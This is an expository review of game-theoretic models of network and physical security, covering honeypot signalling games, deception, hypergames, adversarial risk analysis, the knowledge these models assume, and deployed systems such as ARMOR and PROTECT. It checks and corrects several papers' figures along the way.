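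A defender who counts each address as a separate attacker can also misjudge the probability of each attacker type. In the alarm game with thieves, who gain 5 from a successful attack, and vandals, who gain 1, a defender who commits to an alarm rate should choose 5/6 if more than 2 in 15 attackers are thieves, and 1/2 if fewer are. Suppose three of ten equally active attackers are thieves, and one vandal rotates through 20 addresses while everyone else uses one. The defender counts 3 thieves among 29 attackers and chooses 1/2. Its utility is −1.25, but would have been −0.83 at 5/6.

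Collins and colleagues recommend that models of persistent threats either include a real mechanism for attribution or use solutions that don't require exact knowledge of who is playing. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) takes the second approach in a model of hackers, or "hats", who choose between an open system and a closed one. A hacker's chance of winning depends on how many others target the same system and how skilled they are. Nobody knows the total number, which follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ:

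P(n hackers) = e^(−λ) λⁿ / n!

With λ = 3, the chance that there are no hackers is about 5 percent, the chance of exactly one is 15 percent, and the chance of two or more is 80 percent. The players need to know λ, but not the actual number of hackers. The Poisson distribution is convenient because a hacker in the game has the same belief about the number of other hackers as an outsider has about the total. The paper argues that its results also hold for many other distributions. This approach, which comes from the economist Roger Myerson, has to treat players symmetrically, so it cannot single out a particular attacker.

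A defender who needs to tell its attackers apart can try to make them reveal what they are after. In *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025), the defender commits to a mixed strategy for placing honeypots in each layer of a network, and several attackers observe it and respond. Their choices show their aims, which helps the defender choose its strategy. An attacker who understands this can pretend to have other aims, and the defender may still not know whether two addresses that go after the same files belong to one person or two.

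## Deception, and what each side believes about the other's beliefs

Honeypots can mislead an attacker into wasting effort on a decoy, or into leaving a real machine alone for fear that it is a honeypot. Attackers can mislead defenders too, for example by feigning preferences while the defender is learning from their attacks. A deceptive player controls part of its opponent's information, so it has to predict how the opponent will interpret that information.

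### A signalling game with honeypots

In a signalling game, a sender knows something that a receiver does not. The game has four steps:

1. Chance draws the sender's type from a prior that both players know.
2. The sender sees its type and chooses a signal.
3. The receiver sees the signal but not the type, and updates its belief about the type by Bayes' rule.
4. The receiver acts.

The usual solution is the perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games*, give its three conditions:

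- Each type of sender chooses the signals that give it the highest expected utility, given how the receiver responds.
- After every signal, the receiver chooses the action that is best for it given its belief.
- The receiver's beliefs follow from Bayes' rule after any signal that the sender sometimes uses. After a signal that the sender never uses, the receiver may hold any belief that supports its response.

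In one model, each machine on a network is a sender whose type is either real or honeypot. The signal is how active the machine looks from outside. How active a real machine looks depends on its work, so a fixed share of real machines look busy and the rest look quiet. The defender chooses how active its honeypots look. The attacker then decides whether to attack each machine.

Suppose a quarter of the real machines look busy. The following payoffs fit the model, with the defender's first.

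| | Attacker attacks | Attacker leaves it alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real machine, quiet | −4, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Real machine, busy | −6, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Honeypot, quiet | 1, −3 | −1, 0 |
| Honeypot, busy | 2, −5 | −2, 0 |

A honeypot costs the defender 1 to run and another 1 to keep busy. With these numbers, the attacker wants to attack a machine if it is more likely to be real than to be a honeypot.

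Take a network of 80 real machines and 40 honeypots, so that the prior probability of a honeypot is 1/3. Twenty of the real machines look busy. If the defender makes 20 of its honeypots look busy too, a busy machine has a 20/(20 + 20) = 1/2 chance of being a honeypot, and a quiet one has a 20/(20 + 60) = 1/4 chance. In general, if p is the share of honeypots in the network, d the share of honeypots that look busy, and γ the share of real machines that do, the attacker's belief after seeing a busy machine is

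μ = pd / (pd + (1 − p)γ).

The signal carries no information when honeypots look busy as often as real machines do (d = γ). The attacker's belief is then p whatever it sees.

The equilibrium depends on the share of honeypots:

| Share of honeypots, p | Honeypots that look busy | Busy machines attacked | Quiet machines attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1/5 | All | All | All |
| Between 1/5 and 1/2 | (1 − p)/(4p) | 3/4 | All |
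| Above 1/2 | (1 − p)/(4p) | 1/4 | None |

Honeypots look busy as often as real machines do only when p, the share of honeypots, is exactly 1/2. When p is lower, honeypots look busy more often, because an attack on a busy honeypot is worth more to the defender. A machine that looks busy is then more likely to be a honeypot than one that doesn't, but the attacker still attacks many busy machines because the real ones among them are so valuable.

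Without honeypots, the defender's average payoff per real machine is −4.5. It rises to about −3.1 as the share of honeypots approaches one half. Just above one half it jumps to about −1.4, because the attacker stops attacking quiet machines. Beyond that, extra honeypots only add cost, so the defender does best when just over half of its machines are honeypots.

Even then, the attacker has to attack a quarter of the busy machines. If it never attacked them, the defender would save money by letting its honeypots go quiet, and every machine still busy would be real. The alarm game has the same structure. A defender who could commit to keeping a quarter of its honeypots busy would deter every attack and get a payoff of about −1.25.

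### Disguising real machines

Carroll and Grosu (2011), in *A Game Theoretic Investigation of Deception in Network Security*, study a deception game in which the defender can also disguise a real machine as a honeypot. They work out which combinations of disguises and attacks are perfect Bayesian equilibria. Hossain and Calboreanu (2026), in *From Reconnaissance to Response*, object that the payoffs in such models are arbitrary constants with no connection to measured vulnerabilities or financial losses. The same objection applies to the numbers in the example above.

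Suppose the defender in that example could also choose how the real machines look, and just over half of all the machines are honeypots. In one equilibrium every machine looks quiet, so the attacker learns nothing and attacks nothing, and the defender gets about −1, the cost of running the honeypots. This equilibrium holds only if the attacker, on seeing a busy machine, would think it at least as likely to be a honeypot as a real machine. Otherwise the attacker would attack it, and the defender could gain by making a honeypot look busy. Bayes' rule can't determine this belief, because the attacker never sees a busy machine in this equilibrium.

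*Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots* is about real machines that display the signs of a honeypot. It argues that attackers who recognise a honeypot tend to think they have outsmarted the defender, and so are less likely to notice subtler tricks. But its experiments suggest that people can detect fairly subtle clues to deception in otherwise normal text, so attackers may also see through clumsy disguises.

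In ordinary signalling games, the receiver can't test whether a signal is honest. Suppose every machine looks quiet, half of them are honeypots, and the attacker has a test that identifies a machine correctly 80 percent of the time. A machine the test identifies as real has only a 20 percent chance of being a honeypot, so the attacker attacks it. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) adds a detector of this kind, which sometimes warns the receiver when the sender is deceiving it. In its model, detectors designed to catch more deception encourage more honest signalling than detectors designed to raise fewer false alarms. A deceptive sender sometimes benefits from an accurate detector.

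### Attackers who know about the deception, and attackers who don't

*Deceiving Cyber Adversaries* (Schlenker, Thakoor and colleagues, 2018) considers an intruder who scans a network before attacking to find out what each system runs, and a defender who can falsify some of the results. In its Cyber Deception Game, the defender chooses how each system will appear, within technical limits and a budget. The attacker then picks an appearance and attacks a random system that has it. The game is zero-sum, and the defender can't randomise because administrators rarely reconfigure a network.

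They compare two extreme kinds of attacker. A powerful attacker knows the value of every configuration and how many systems of each kind the defender has given each appearance, but it can't tell apart systems that look the same. A naive attacker ranks appearances in a fixed order, for example by the severity scores in a public database of vulnerabilities. The defender knows this ranking but can't influence it.

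Their example has three systems, worth 10, 0 and 6 to the attacker. The first must look like a Linux machine and the third like a Windows machine, but the defender can make the second look like either. The table shows the defender's expected loss.

| Attacker | Worthless system looks like Linux | Worthless system looks like Windows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Powerful | 6 | 10 |
| Naive, prefers Linux | 5 | 10 |
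| Naive, prefers Windows | 6 | 3 |

If the worthless system looks like Linux, a Linux target is worth (10 + 0)/2 = 5 on average and the Windows target is worth 6, so a powerful attacker chooses Windows. With this disguise, the defender's expected loss is at most 6, whatever the attacker knows. If the defender is sure that the attacker is naive and prefers Windows, it can halve its expected loss to 3 by making the worthless system look like Windows instead, but it will lose 10 if it is wrong. If the defender could make all three systems look the same, a powerful attacker would expect only 16/3, or about 5.3. Schlenker and colleagues proved that no disguise can reduce a powerful attacker's expected gain below this average, so making all the systems look the same is optimal when possible.

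In random games, defences designed for a naive attacker did much worse against a powerful one, while those designed for a powerful attacker missed a large gain against a naive one. Finding the best disguise is NP-hard against either kind of attacker, but easy against a naive one if the defender has no budget limit.

Thakoor, Tambe and colleagues (2019), in *General-Sum Cyber Deception Games*, call two of these assumptions unrealistic: that the game is zero-sum, and that the defender knows the attacker's preferences perfectly. Four of them worked on both papers. Their model drops the zero-sum assumption and allows the defender to be uncertain about the attacker's preferences.

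### Committing to a policy for giving out information

A defender that can commit to a mixed strategy may also be able to commit to a policy for what it tells attackers. In *Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, by Xu, Freeman and colleagues, the leader chooses its action and then sends the follower a signal that depends on that action. The follower knows the policy, so it can work out what each signal implies.

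Their example is about two competing firms, but it translates easily to security. One guard can protect either of two servers. With probability 0.55 the attacker is interested only in server 1, where it gains 2 if the guard is elsewhere. With probability 0.45 it is interested only in server 2, where it gains 1 if the guard is elsewhere. In either case, it loses 1 if it meets the guard. The defender gets 1 if the attacker gives up and 0 otherwise.

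The defender must guard server 1 at least two thirds of the time to deter the first type, and server 2 at least half of the time to deter the second. One guard can't do both. Without signals, the defender's best choice is to deter the more common type, for a payoff of 0.55.

Now suppose the defender splits the guard's time equally and can send each type of attacker a different message. It tells the second type nothing, because the even split is enough to deter that type. It warns the first type whenever the guard is at server 1, and half of the time when the guard is at server 2. A warning then means the guard is at server 1 with probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, which is just enough to deter an attack. The first type gets a warning three quarters of the time.

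The policy gives the defender 0.55 × 3/4 + 0.45 = 0.8625. The paper's figure is 0.875, which would be correct if the two types were equally likely.

The defender can do this only if it knows the attacker's type when it sends the message, or can send different messages to different places, such as signs at different railway stations. If attackers can choose which message to listen to, the second type will listen to the first type's, because it is more informative. Xu, Freeman and colleagues give a policy that removes this temptation. It leaves the guard idle one time in eleven, and it gives the defender about 0.78. (The paper's figure, 0.773, again fits equally likely types.)

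The defender gains nothing from signalling if it has to send the same signal to every attacker type. It also gains nothing in a zero-sum game, because the attacker will use anything it learns against the defender. Where signals do help, they can also make the computation easier. Finding the best mixed strategy against several attacker types is NP-hard, but the best combination of strategy and signals can be found with a linear program. In target-coverage games with several attacker types, however, the problem is NP-hard even with signals.

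### When the defender can't avoid giving information away

A defender that puts extra guards around one building will make attackers suspect that the building is important. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem. One of several sites holds a real asset, and only the defender knows which. At each step, the defender adds resources to one site and the attacker, who can see where the resources go, moves through a graph.

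In their numerical example, the attacker crosses a four-by-four grid with two candidate sites. Both players know that the asset is at site 0 with probability 0.2 and at site 1 with probability 0.8. The defender earns 1 for each step in which it adds resources to the true site before the attacker arrives, and loses 25 if the attacker reaches that site.

In equilibrium, the defender starts by sending resources to site 0 with probability 0.71 if the asset is there and 0.16 if it isn't. An attacker who sees resources go to site 0 raises its probability for that site from 0.2 to

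(0.2 × 0.71) / (0.2 × 0.71 + 0.8 × 0.16) ≈ 0.53.

Along the path that Pan and colleagues examine, the defender then keeps adding resources to site 0 whichever site holds the asset, so the attacker learns nothing more. When the attacker reaches the fork between the two sites, a belief of 0.53 makes them equally attractive.

| What the attacker can learn | Defender's expected payoff |
| --- | --- |
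| Nothing from the resources, so it heads for the likelier site | −16 |
| Whatever it can infer from the resources in equilibrium | −16.68 |
| Where the asset is | −20.6 |

Pan and colleagues compare the last two rows and credit the defender's informational advantage with a 19 percent improvement. But the defender would do even better if the attacker couldn't see the resources at all. This agrees with the result that signals can't help a defender in a zero-sum game. The deception here limits what the defender reveals, so well that being watched lowers the defender's payoff by only 0.68. If the defender always added resources to the true site, an attacker who understood this would hold the defender's payoff to −20.6.

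### The shared prior

These equilibria all assume that the two sides start from the same probabilities, and that each knows this about the other. In the honeypot game, both must know what share of the machines are honeypots. Suppose just over half of the defender's machines are honeypots, but the attacker thinks the share is 40 percent and plays the equilibrium for that share. It then attacks every quiet machine and three quarters of the busy ones, and the defender gets about −3.1 instead of −1.4. Honeypots deter an attacker only if it believes they are there, so a defender who follows this model should advertise how many it has.

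Learning removes only part of the problem. Xu, Chen and colleagues also prove that players who learn from each other's past behaviour reach the best equilibrium for the defender if the defender's share of honeypots is close enough to the optimum. But the attacker learns how often honeypots look busy by counting busy machines, and to do this it must already know the share of honeypots and how often real machines look busy.

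The main argument for a shared prior is that rational people should disagree only if they have different information. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. So a defender and an attacker who share a prior can't openly disagree about how likely an attack is to succeed. Stephen Morris argued in 1995 that rationality doesn't require people to start from the same prior.

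### Hypergames

P. G. Bennett introduced hypergames in 1977 for conflicts in which each side may perceive a different game. If G is the real game, the attacker and defender play the games they perceive, G_A and G_D respectively. Neither side in a first-level hypergame realises that the other sees the game differently, while a second-level hypergame has at least one side that realises this.

The alarm game can illustrate this. Suppose a successful attack is really worth 9 to the attacker, but the defender thinks it is worth 5. The attacker in turn thinks that a breach costs the defender 10, when it really costs 5. Each plays the equilibrium of the game it perceives:

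| | Alarm rate | Attack rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defender's perceived game | 5/6 | 1/5 |
| Attacker's perceived game | 9/10 | 1/10 |
| What happens | 5/6 | 1/10 |

The attacker and the defender are both making a mistake. With a prize of 9 and an alarm rate of 5/6, the attacker should always attack. At an attack rate of 1/10, the defender would lose less by never raising the alarm. Neither notices, because each misjudges what the other is doing. Both would see their errors from a few months of records, so a hypergame model also needs to describe how perceptions change.

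In *Foureye*, Wan, Cho and colleagues simulate a hypergame between a defender and a well-resourced attacker on a network of 500 devices. The attacker goes through six stages, from reconnaissance to stealing data. Each side has eight strategies. Four of the defender's are conventional, such as patching, and four are deceptive: honeypots, false information, fake encryption keys and hiding network links. Each player estimates the other's next move from past moves. The less certain it is, the more weight it gives to the worst case.

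They compare four versions of the game, with and without deception, and with and without each player seeing which strategy the other uses.

| Deception | Players see each other's strategies | How long the system survives | Defender's expected utility | Attacker's expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | Longest | Lowest | In between |
| Yes | Yes | Second longest | In between | Highest |
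| No | Yes | Shorter than with deception | Highest | In between |
| No | No | Shorter than with deception | In between | Lowest |

The version in which the system survives longest gives the defender the lowest expected utility. The defender's utility function counts the costs and immediate effects of each move but not the system's survival. A defender who chose among the four versions by expected utility would pick the one in which both sides see everything and there is no deception.

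The effect on the attacker's uncertainty also needs some explaining. Wan and colleagues set it at

1 − exp(−λ(1 + (1 − a)δ)/T),

where T is how long the attacker has watched the system, a is its chance of detecting deception, δ is 1 if the defender is using deception and 0 if not, and λ is a constant. With λ = 1 and a = 0, deception raises a new attacker's uncertainty from 0.63 to 0.86. After ten periods, the figures are 0.10 and 0.18. Yet the average attacker in the simulation was less uncertain when the defender used deception. The reason is that a defender who uses deception lets low-risk intruders stay so that it can study them, and they learn about the system in the meantime.

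This difference also weakens the comparison, because the defender without deception removes intruders as soon as it detects them, so the versions differ in more than deception. The model also assumes that studying intruders makes the detection system more accurate, which is part of why deception does well. The players know each other's action sets and payoffs, and their views of the game differ only in what each expects the other to do and how far each thinks the attack has progressed.

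### Adversarial risk analysis

David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks proposed a different approach in 2009, called adversarial risk analysis. It gives up on finding an equilibrium and advises only the defender. The defender treats the attacker's choice as uncertain, like the weather, but estimates its probabilities by thinking through the attacker's decision:

1. The defender writes down its own utilities.
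2. It puts probability distributions on the attacker's utilities and on the attacker's beliefs.
3. It draws many samples from these distributions and works out the attacker's best action in each.
4. It uses the frequency of each action as its probability and chooses the defence with the highest expected utility.

The attacker doesn't have to share or even know any of these distributions. If the attacker sees the defence before acting, step 2 needs no distribution for what the attacker expects the defender to do. The method then amounts to solving a Bayesian Stackelberg game with the defender's own probabilities.

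If the attacker can't see the defence, the defender has to estimate what the attacker expects, and a small change in that estimate can reverse the advice. Suppose the defender in the alarm game thinks that the prize is equally likely to be 5 or 9. The attacker will attack if it expects an alarm rate below 5/6 when the prize is 5, or below 9/10 when the prize is 9. If the defender thinks that the expected rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 100 percent, it estimates the probability of an attack at (1/6 + 1/2)/2 = 1/3. This is above 1/5, so the defender should raise the alarm. If it thinks that the expected rate is between 85 and 100 percent, the estimate falls to (0 + 1/3)/2 = 1/6, and the defender should stay silent.

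The defender could model the attacker's expectation in more detail by asking how the attacker would analyse the defender's decision. But this leads back to the regress of beliefs that Harsanyi avoided by assuming a shared prior. In practice the analyst has to stop this chain of reasoning somewhere, and the answer can depend on where. Suppose the chain starts with a defender who raises the alarm at random half of the time, and an attacker with a prize of 5. The best responses then follow the alarm game's usual cycle (attack, alarm, wait, silence), so the advice to the defender reverses each time the chain gets two steps longer.

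The defender can reduce this problem by assigning probabilities to several lengths of the chain, but those probabilities are also guesses. They are at least explicit and the defender's own, whereas an equilibrium model relies on the attacker sharing its assumptions.

### Learning with a wrong model

In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player relies on whichever of its models fits best, even if all of them are wrong. Kim Hammar and colleagues study how players might learn to reach one. Each player holds a conjecture, a probability distribution over its candidate models, and updates it by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. It then improves its strategy by simulating the next few moves under that conjecture.

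A defender can become almost certain of a model that fits its data poorly if the alternatives it considers fit worse. Suppose it has two models of its alert system, one predicting alerts on 5 percent of days and the other on 20 percent, when the true figure is 10 percent. On average, each day's evidence slightly favours the 5 percent model, and after a year the odds are typically around 350 to 1 in its favour, even though alerts occur on twice as many days as it predicts. Bayes' rule doesn't reveal this mismatch because it only compares the candidate models with each other. The defender could find it by checking the model's predictions against the records.

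The defender's actions also affect what it observes. A defender who blocks most traffic will see few alerts, and the model that best fits those observations may differ from the one that would best fit an open network. The equilibrium therefore has to determine the strategies and the models together.

### Predictions for every information structure

Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris asked what an analyst can predict without knowing what the players observe. Their answer uses a hypothetical mediator who knows the true state and privately recommends an action to each player. If every player wants to follow the recommendation they receive, the result is a Bayes correlated equilibrium. Bergemann and Morris proved that these are exactly the outcomes that can arise in equilibrium if the players may have any additional information at all.

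In the network where every machine looks quiet and half are honeypots, the attacker might know nothing more, or it might have a reliable test for honeypots or a stolen inventory. Let r be the share of real machines it attacks and s the share of honeypots it attacks. An attack gains 3 on a real machine and loses 3 on a honeypot, so s can't exceed r if the attacker acts on its information. Every outcome with s ≤ r is possible.

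The defender's payoff per real machine is −4r + 2s − 1. Its best outcome is −1, when the attacker attacks nothing, and its worst is −5, when the attacker attacks every real machine and no honeypots. The worst outcome is lower than the −4 the defender would get without honeypots because the defender has also paid for them. If the attacker attacks everything, the defender gets −3.

This range holds whatever the attacker can find out, provided the attacker knows the payoffs and the share of honeypots. If the attacker starts out thinking that only 40 percent of the machines are honeypots, it will attack at least a third of the real machines whatever it observes. The defender's best possible payoff then falls from −1 to about −2.3, and the worst is still −5.

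## Why unstated or unrealistic knowledge assumptions limit practical use

Game-theoretic software has scheduled police checkpoints at an airport and Coast Guard patrols in a port, but Collins and colleagues believe that hardly anyone uses it to defend computer networks. They blame this mainly on what the models require a defender to know. Their argument has five steps:

1. Security papers offer an equilibrium as advice, which the defender is supposed to compute and then follow.
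2. Computing it usually takes the whole game, including what the attacker wants and can do.
3. Papers don't say exactly what each player has to know.
4. Much of what they assume, openly or not, is knowledge that real defenders don't have.
5. Practitioners therefore can't judge whether a result fits their network, and couldn't apply it if it did.

A paper can leave an assumption unstated or make an implausible one without doing both. Korzhyk and colleagues' target-coverage model treats both players' utilities as common knowledge, an implausible assumption that they openly call "at best an approximation of the truth". Another paper may never mention its assumption that the defender knows the cost of its own alarms, but most defenders could meet that assumption.

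### Advice or prediction

Economists usually treat an equilibrium as a prediction of where players will settle, which no player has to calculate. But a company installing its first detection system has no record of attacks to adjust to. To start at the alarm game's equilibrium rate of 5/6, someone has to calculate that rate from the attacker's prize and penalty.

Some security papers predict how players will behave instead of advising them. Collins and colleagues point out that models of threat-information sharing usually take the view of an authority that wants to know how firms would respond to a policy before introducing it. Such a prediction needs at least as much knowledge as advice does, since the authority has to know every firm's utilities. Stackelberg models advise the defender based on a prediction of the attacker's response, so the advice can be bad if the prediction is wrong.

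### How much of the game a defender needs

Collins and colleagues claim that most kinds of equilibrium can't be computed without the full game, citing a 2010 paper by Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour. Hart and Mansour show that if each player starts out knowing only its own payoffs, the amount of communication needed to reach an equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players. This is weak support in a field where most models have two players. The alarm game supports the claim more directly, since nobody can calculate 5/6 without the attacker's payoffs.

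A defender may not need the equilibrium, though. Worst-case play, such as always raising the alarm, requires knowing only the defender's own losses and the attacker's possible actions, although its guarantee doesn't cover attacks missing from that list. A defender needs to know the whole game to find the exact equilibrium of a general game, but not for every useful defence.

### What missing knowledge costs

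Missing knowledge sometimes makes little difference to a player's payoff. In 2009, Jens Grossklags, Benjamin Johnson and Nicolas Christin proposed a measure of this difference called the price of uncertainty, which is the largest gap between a player's expected payoff with complete information and without it. They applied it to games in which the users of a network each decide how much to protect themselves, and asked when an expert user should gather information about the others' incentives. They measured the gap both as a difference and as a ratio, and found that the two measures can disagree substantially.

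In the alarm game, a defender who commits to an alarm rate and knows only that the attacker's prize is either 5 or 9 can get a payoff of −0.90 in either case. Knowing that the prize was 5 would raise the payoff to −0.83, and knowing that it was 9 would change nothing, so uncertainty lowers the payoff by at most 0.07. If both prizes are equally likely, finding out which is right is worth at most 0.03 per round to the defender, while investigating a single alarm costs 1.

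A defender that is wrongly certain the prize is 5 loses 0.77, more than ten times what it loses by admitting that it doesn't know the prize. This supports Collins and colleagues' argument that models should represent uncertainty openly, but not the stronger claim that a model is useless to anyone who lacks the exact numbers.

### Systems in use at airports and ports

Defenders have used several systems that solve Stackelberg games.

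| System | User | What it schedules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARMOR | Los Angeles airport police, from August 2007 | Road checkpoints and dog patrols |
| IRIS | US Federal Air Marshals, from October 2009 | Marshals on flights |
| GUARDS | US Transportation Security Administration, in testing by 2009 | Security activities at airports |
| PROTECT | US Coast Guard in Boston, from April 2011 | Boat patrols |

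These users had to supply payoffs for attackers they had never met. ARMOR divides attackers into types, such as terrorists, drug smugglers and petty criminals, and gives each type a probability. In *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009) say that the software makes the best use of a fixed number of officers, "assuming the rewards are accurately modeled".

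IRIS needed far more numbers. In a target-coverage game, each target has four payoffs, one for each player when it is guarded and one for each when it is not, so 10,000 flights would need 40,000 payoffs. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues, in *Security Applications*, estimate that a problem of this kind can need up to hundreds of thousands of values. They broke the experts' judgements into smaller parts so that software could fill in much of the model, but still describe the process as very labour intensive.

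An, Shieh and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT*, describe how the Coast Guard's system gets its payoffs. A contracted company of risk analysts assigned values to the targets in the port, based on factors such as economic damage and loss of life. If a patrol stops an attack on a target with probability A, its payoff there is

A × R + (1 − A) × P,

where R is the defender's reward for stopping the attack and P is its penalty if the attack succeeds. In their example, A is 0.5, R is 150 and P is −50, so the patrol has a payoff of 50.

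The earlier systems allowed for attackers whose interests were not exactly opposed to the defender's, such as a terrorist group that might welcome the publicity from a failed attack. Representing such interests takes more expert knowledge, so An and colleagues made PROTECT's game zero-sum for simplicity, which halves the number of payoffs.

An and colleagues then replaced the perfectly rational attacker with a quantal one, who is less likely to make a mistake the more payoff it would lose. With Boston's payoffs, an attacker with a rationality parameter λ of 0.5 chooses almost at random, and one with λ = 4 nearly always attacks the best target. Coast Guard specialists in terrorist behaviour suggested using a broad range, so the researchers treated every value from 0.5 to 4 as equally likely. The strategy designed for λ = 1.5 did best on average.

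This choice gives up the worst-case guarantee, because no strategy can beat the maximin strategy against a perfectly rational attacker in a zero-sum game. But in simulations, PROTECT's strategy did better than maximin across the range of interest. It was also more robust when crews covered targets up to 10 or 20 percentage points more or less often than planned. The maximin strategy tends to leave several targets tied as the attacker's best choice, so a shortfall in coverage at any of them benefits the attacker.

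### What the users needed to be told

An and colleagues explained the assumptions behind their methods to the Coast Guard, including full rationality. Comments from its headquarters and from a team of mock attackers then led the researchers to drop that assumption. This is good evidence that stating assumptions matters, because the users could reject this one only after hearing it. While helping to build the model, the Coast Guard also reconsidered its own practices and replaced a choice between covering and not covering a place with several levels of activity.

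Users also needed help with the results. One asked why no patrol in a 60-day test had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. When 60 start times are drawn uniformly at random from 24 hours, each hour has about an 8 percent chance, (23/24)⁶⁰, of being missed, so on average nearly two hours of the day will have no patrol starts. Nothing was wrong, but the team had to prepare a plain-language briefing on probability.

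Pita and colleagues found that users also want to be able to overrule the software. The airport police rarely changed ARMOR's schedules, but having the option helped them trust the software.

### Did the systems work?

The airport police reported more arrests for drugs and concealed firearms after adopting ARMOR. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), they kept using it for ten more years based on internal evaluations. But drug and firearm arrests provide little evidence about whether the payoffs assigned to terrorists were right.

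In Boston, the Coast Guard's old patrols peaked on one day of the week, were rare on another, and did not visit the most valuable targets consistently. Both problems disappeared under PROTECT. The mock attackers judged that deterrence had improved, and crews with no extra boats began to report illicit activity that nobody had documented before.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the game theory. Any lottery weighted by the value of the targets would also have removed the weekly pattern. The mock attackers' team also gave the crews better guidance on how to patrol, and An and colleagues credit the improvement to both the guidance and the software.

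According to Pita and colleagues, better tests are hard to run because security agencies don't want to publish their weaknesses, it would be unethical to leave some places less protected for an experiment, and outside events affect the number of planned attacks. Large field tests are still possible. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) reports that a test of TRUSTS, which schedules patrols on public transport, lasted longer and involved more officers than any earlier field test of a security game.

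So the deployments refute the idea that defenders can't obtain the numbers a game needs. They don't show that the numbers were accurate.

### From ports to networks

The required knowledge is easier to get for a port than for a computer network. The Coast Guard knows where its boats are and which structures someone might attack, and PROTECT's model of Boston had only nine patrol areas. The attacker's action set is the list of targets, so the model doesn't have to describe how the attack would work. A network defender may not know which machines are already compromised, and a new exploit can open a route that isn't on the defender's list. That list also goes out of date faster, since software changes more often than bridges and oil terminals do.

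Models are easier to test on networks than at ports because attacks on networks are common. A company that records attempted intrusions every day could test a model's predictions within weeks, whereas terrorist attacks on a port are too rare for anyone to check the assumed payoffs against them. A defender can also list the attacker's actions if the attacker uses only published vulnerabilities. The evidence from airports and ports therefore applies best to networks facing many routine attacks that use known methods, and worst to those facing a skilled intruder who stays hidden.

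### Where the payoffs for a network could come from

Most of the network models that Collins and colleagues reviewed use numbers without units. They recommend basing payoffs on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which calculates a software flaw's severity score from expert ratings of its features. Some models of moving target defence already do this.

Hossain and Calboreanu try a more complete version of this approach, using the 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts. The attackers phoned the company's IT helpdesk and talked their way past its login checks. Hossain and Calboreanu start from the exploitability part of the CVSS score,

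E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI,

whose four factors stand for how remotely the attacker can work, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether it needs another person to do something. They get a score of 2.87, divide it by the maximum of 3.887, and treat the result, 0.739, as the probability that the attack succeeds.

A severity score can't be interpreted this way. Dividing by the maximum treats an attack on any flaw in the easiest category as certain to succeed, although attackers never exploit some easy flaws. The formula also leaves out who would want to attack the machine, what it is worth to them, and whether the defender would notice. A server that holds patient records gets the same exploitability score as one that holds a lunch menu if they have the same flaw. Hossain and Calboreanu also score the helpdesk attack as needing no user interaction, but it worked only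 because an employee cooperated.

The rest of their calculation uses financial data. They estimate an average loss of $92.58 million by simulation and set the cost of isolating the network at $15 million. The defender should isolate the network once it thinks that the probability of an attack is above

15 / (0.739 × 92.58) ≈ 0.219.

The result is close to the alarm game's 1/5 ratio of alarm cost to breach cost, which Collins and colleagues considered poorly justified. A single reliable alert would push the probability of an attack past this threshold, raising it from 2 percent to 38 percent by Bayes' rule.

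The dollar figures are questionable. The $92.58 million is an annual loss, which already includes the expected number of successful attacks per year, so multiplying it by 0.739 counts the chance of success twice. Hossain and Calboreanu's estimates of the loss from one successful attack average $113.5 million, which would lower the threshold to about 18 percent. The $15 million is the estimated ransom that another casino company, Caesars Entertainment, paid in the same year, and it may have little relation to the cost of shutting down a network. In Hossain and Calboreanu's sensitivity analysis, a cost of $5 million lowers the threshold to 7 percent, and a cost of $35 million raises it to 51 percent.

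The threshold doesn't depend on the attacker's payoffs, although Hossain and Calboreanu include them in their game, with a prize of $15 million to $30 million and costs of $50,000 to $250,000. Their rule is an ordinary decision under uncertainty, like that of the operator in the alarm game who has watched the network for a year. Defenders can apply it without the numbers that are hardest to obtain, but they can't use it to predict how attackers would adapt to it.

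Collins and colleagues suggest estimating attackers' costs from data on exploit prices. These prices give some idea of what an attacker would have to pay for a particular tool, but an attacker who wrote the tool or stole a password may have paid much less. Prices also don't measure how much the attacker values the target.

Chatterjee and colleagues recommend using probability distributions for quantities that vary and have been measured many times, such as how long an exploit takes to work, and intervals for quantities about which the defender lacks information, such as what an unknown intruder stands to gain. By this rule, the defender should usually represent the attacker's payoffs as intervals and its own losses as distributions.

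### Is it true that hardly anyone uses these models?

Collins and colleagues say that practitioners hardly use game theory, but qualify this with "to our knowledge". They reviewed published papers on only four applications and did not survey security teams, who have good reasons not to publish how they choose their defences.

A possible counterexample comes from Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, who work mainly at the company Alias Robotics. They built a system that gives equilibria to AI agents that test networks by trying to break into them. It repeats four steps:

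1. The agent works on the target and keeps a log.
2. After about 80 uses of its tools, a language model turns the log into an attack graph.
3. A program computes the equilibrium of a zero-sum game on this graph. The attacker starts from an unknown node and moves towards a target, and the defender chooses which nodes to inspect.
4. A language model turns the result into a short briefing, which goes into the agent's instructions.

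In one example, the defender inspects one node 67 percent of the time and another 33 percent, which holds the attacker's chance of success to 3.5 percent. Computing such an equilibrium takes less than five milliseconds.

The briefings raised the agents' success rate from 20.0 to 42.9 percent on a test that involved Shellshock, a well-known flaw from 2014. The test had only 44 runs, so the difference amounts to a handful of successes. It is also unclear how much the equilibrium itself contributed. One passage gives the same 20.0 percent for a version that described the equilibrium with a fixed template. If that is right, the equilibrium helped only after a language model had interpreted it.

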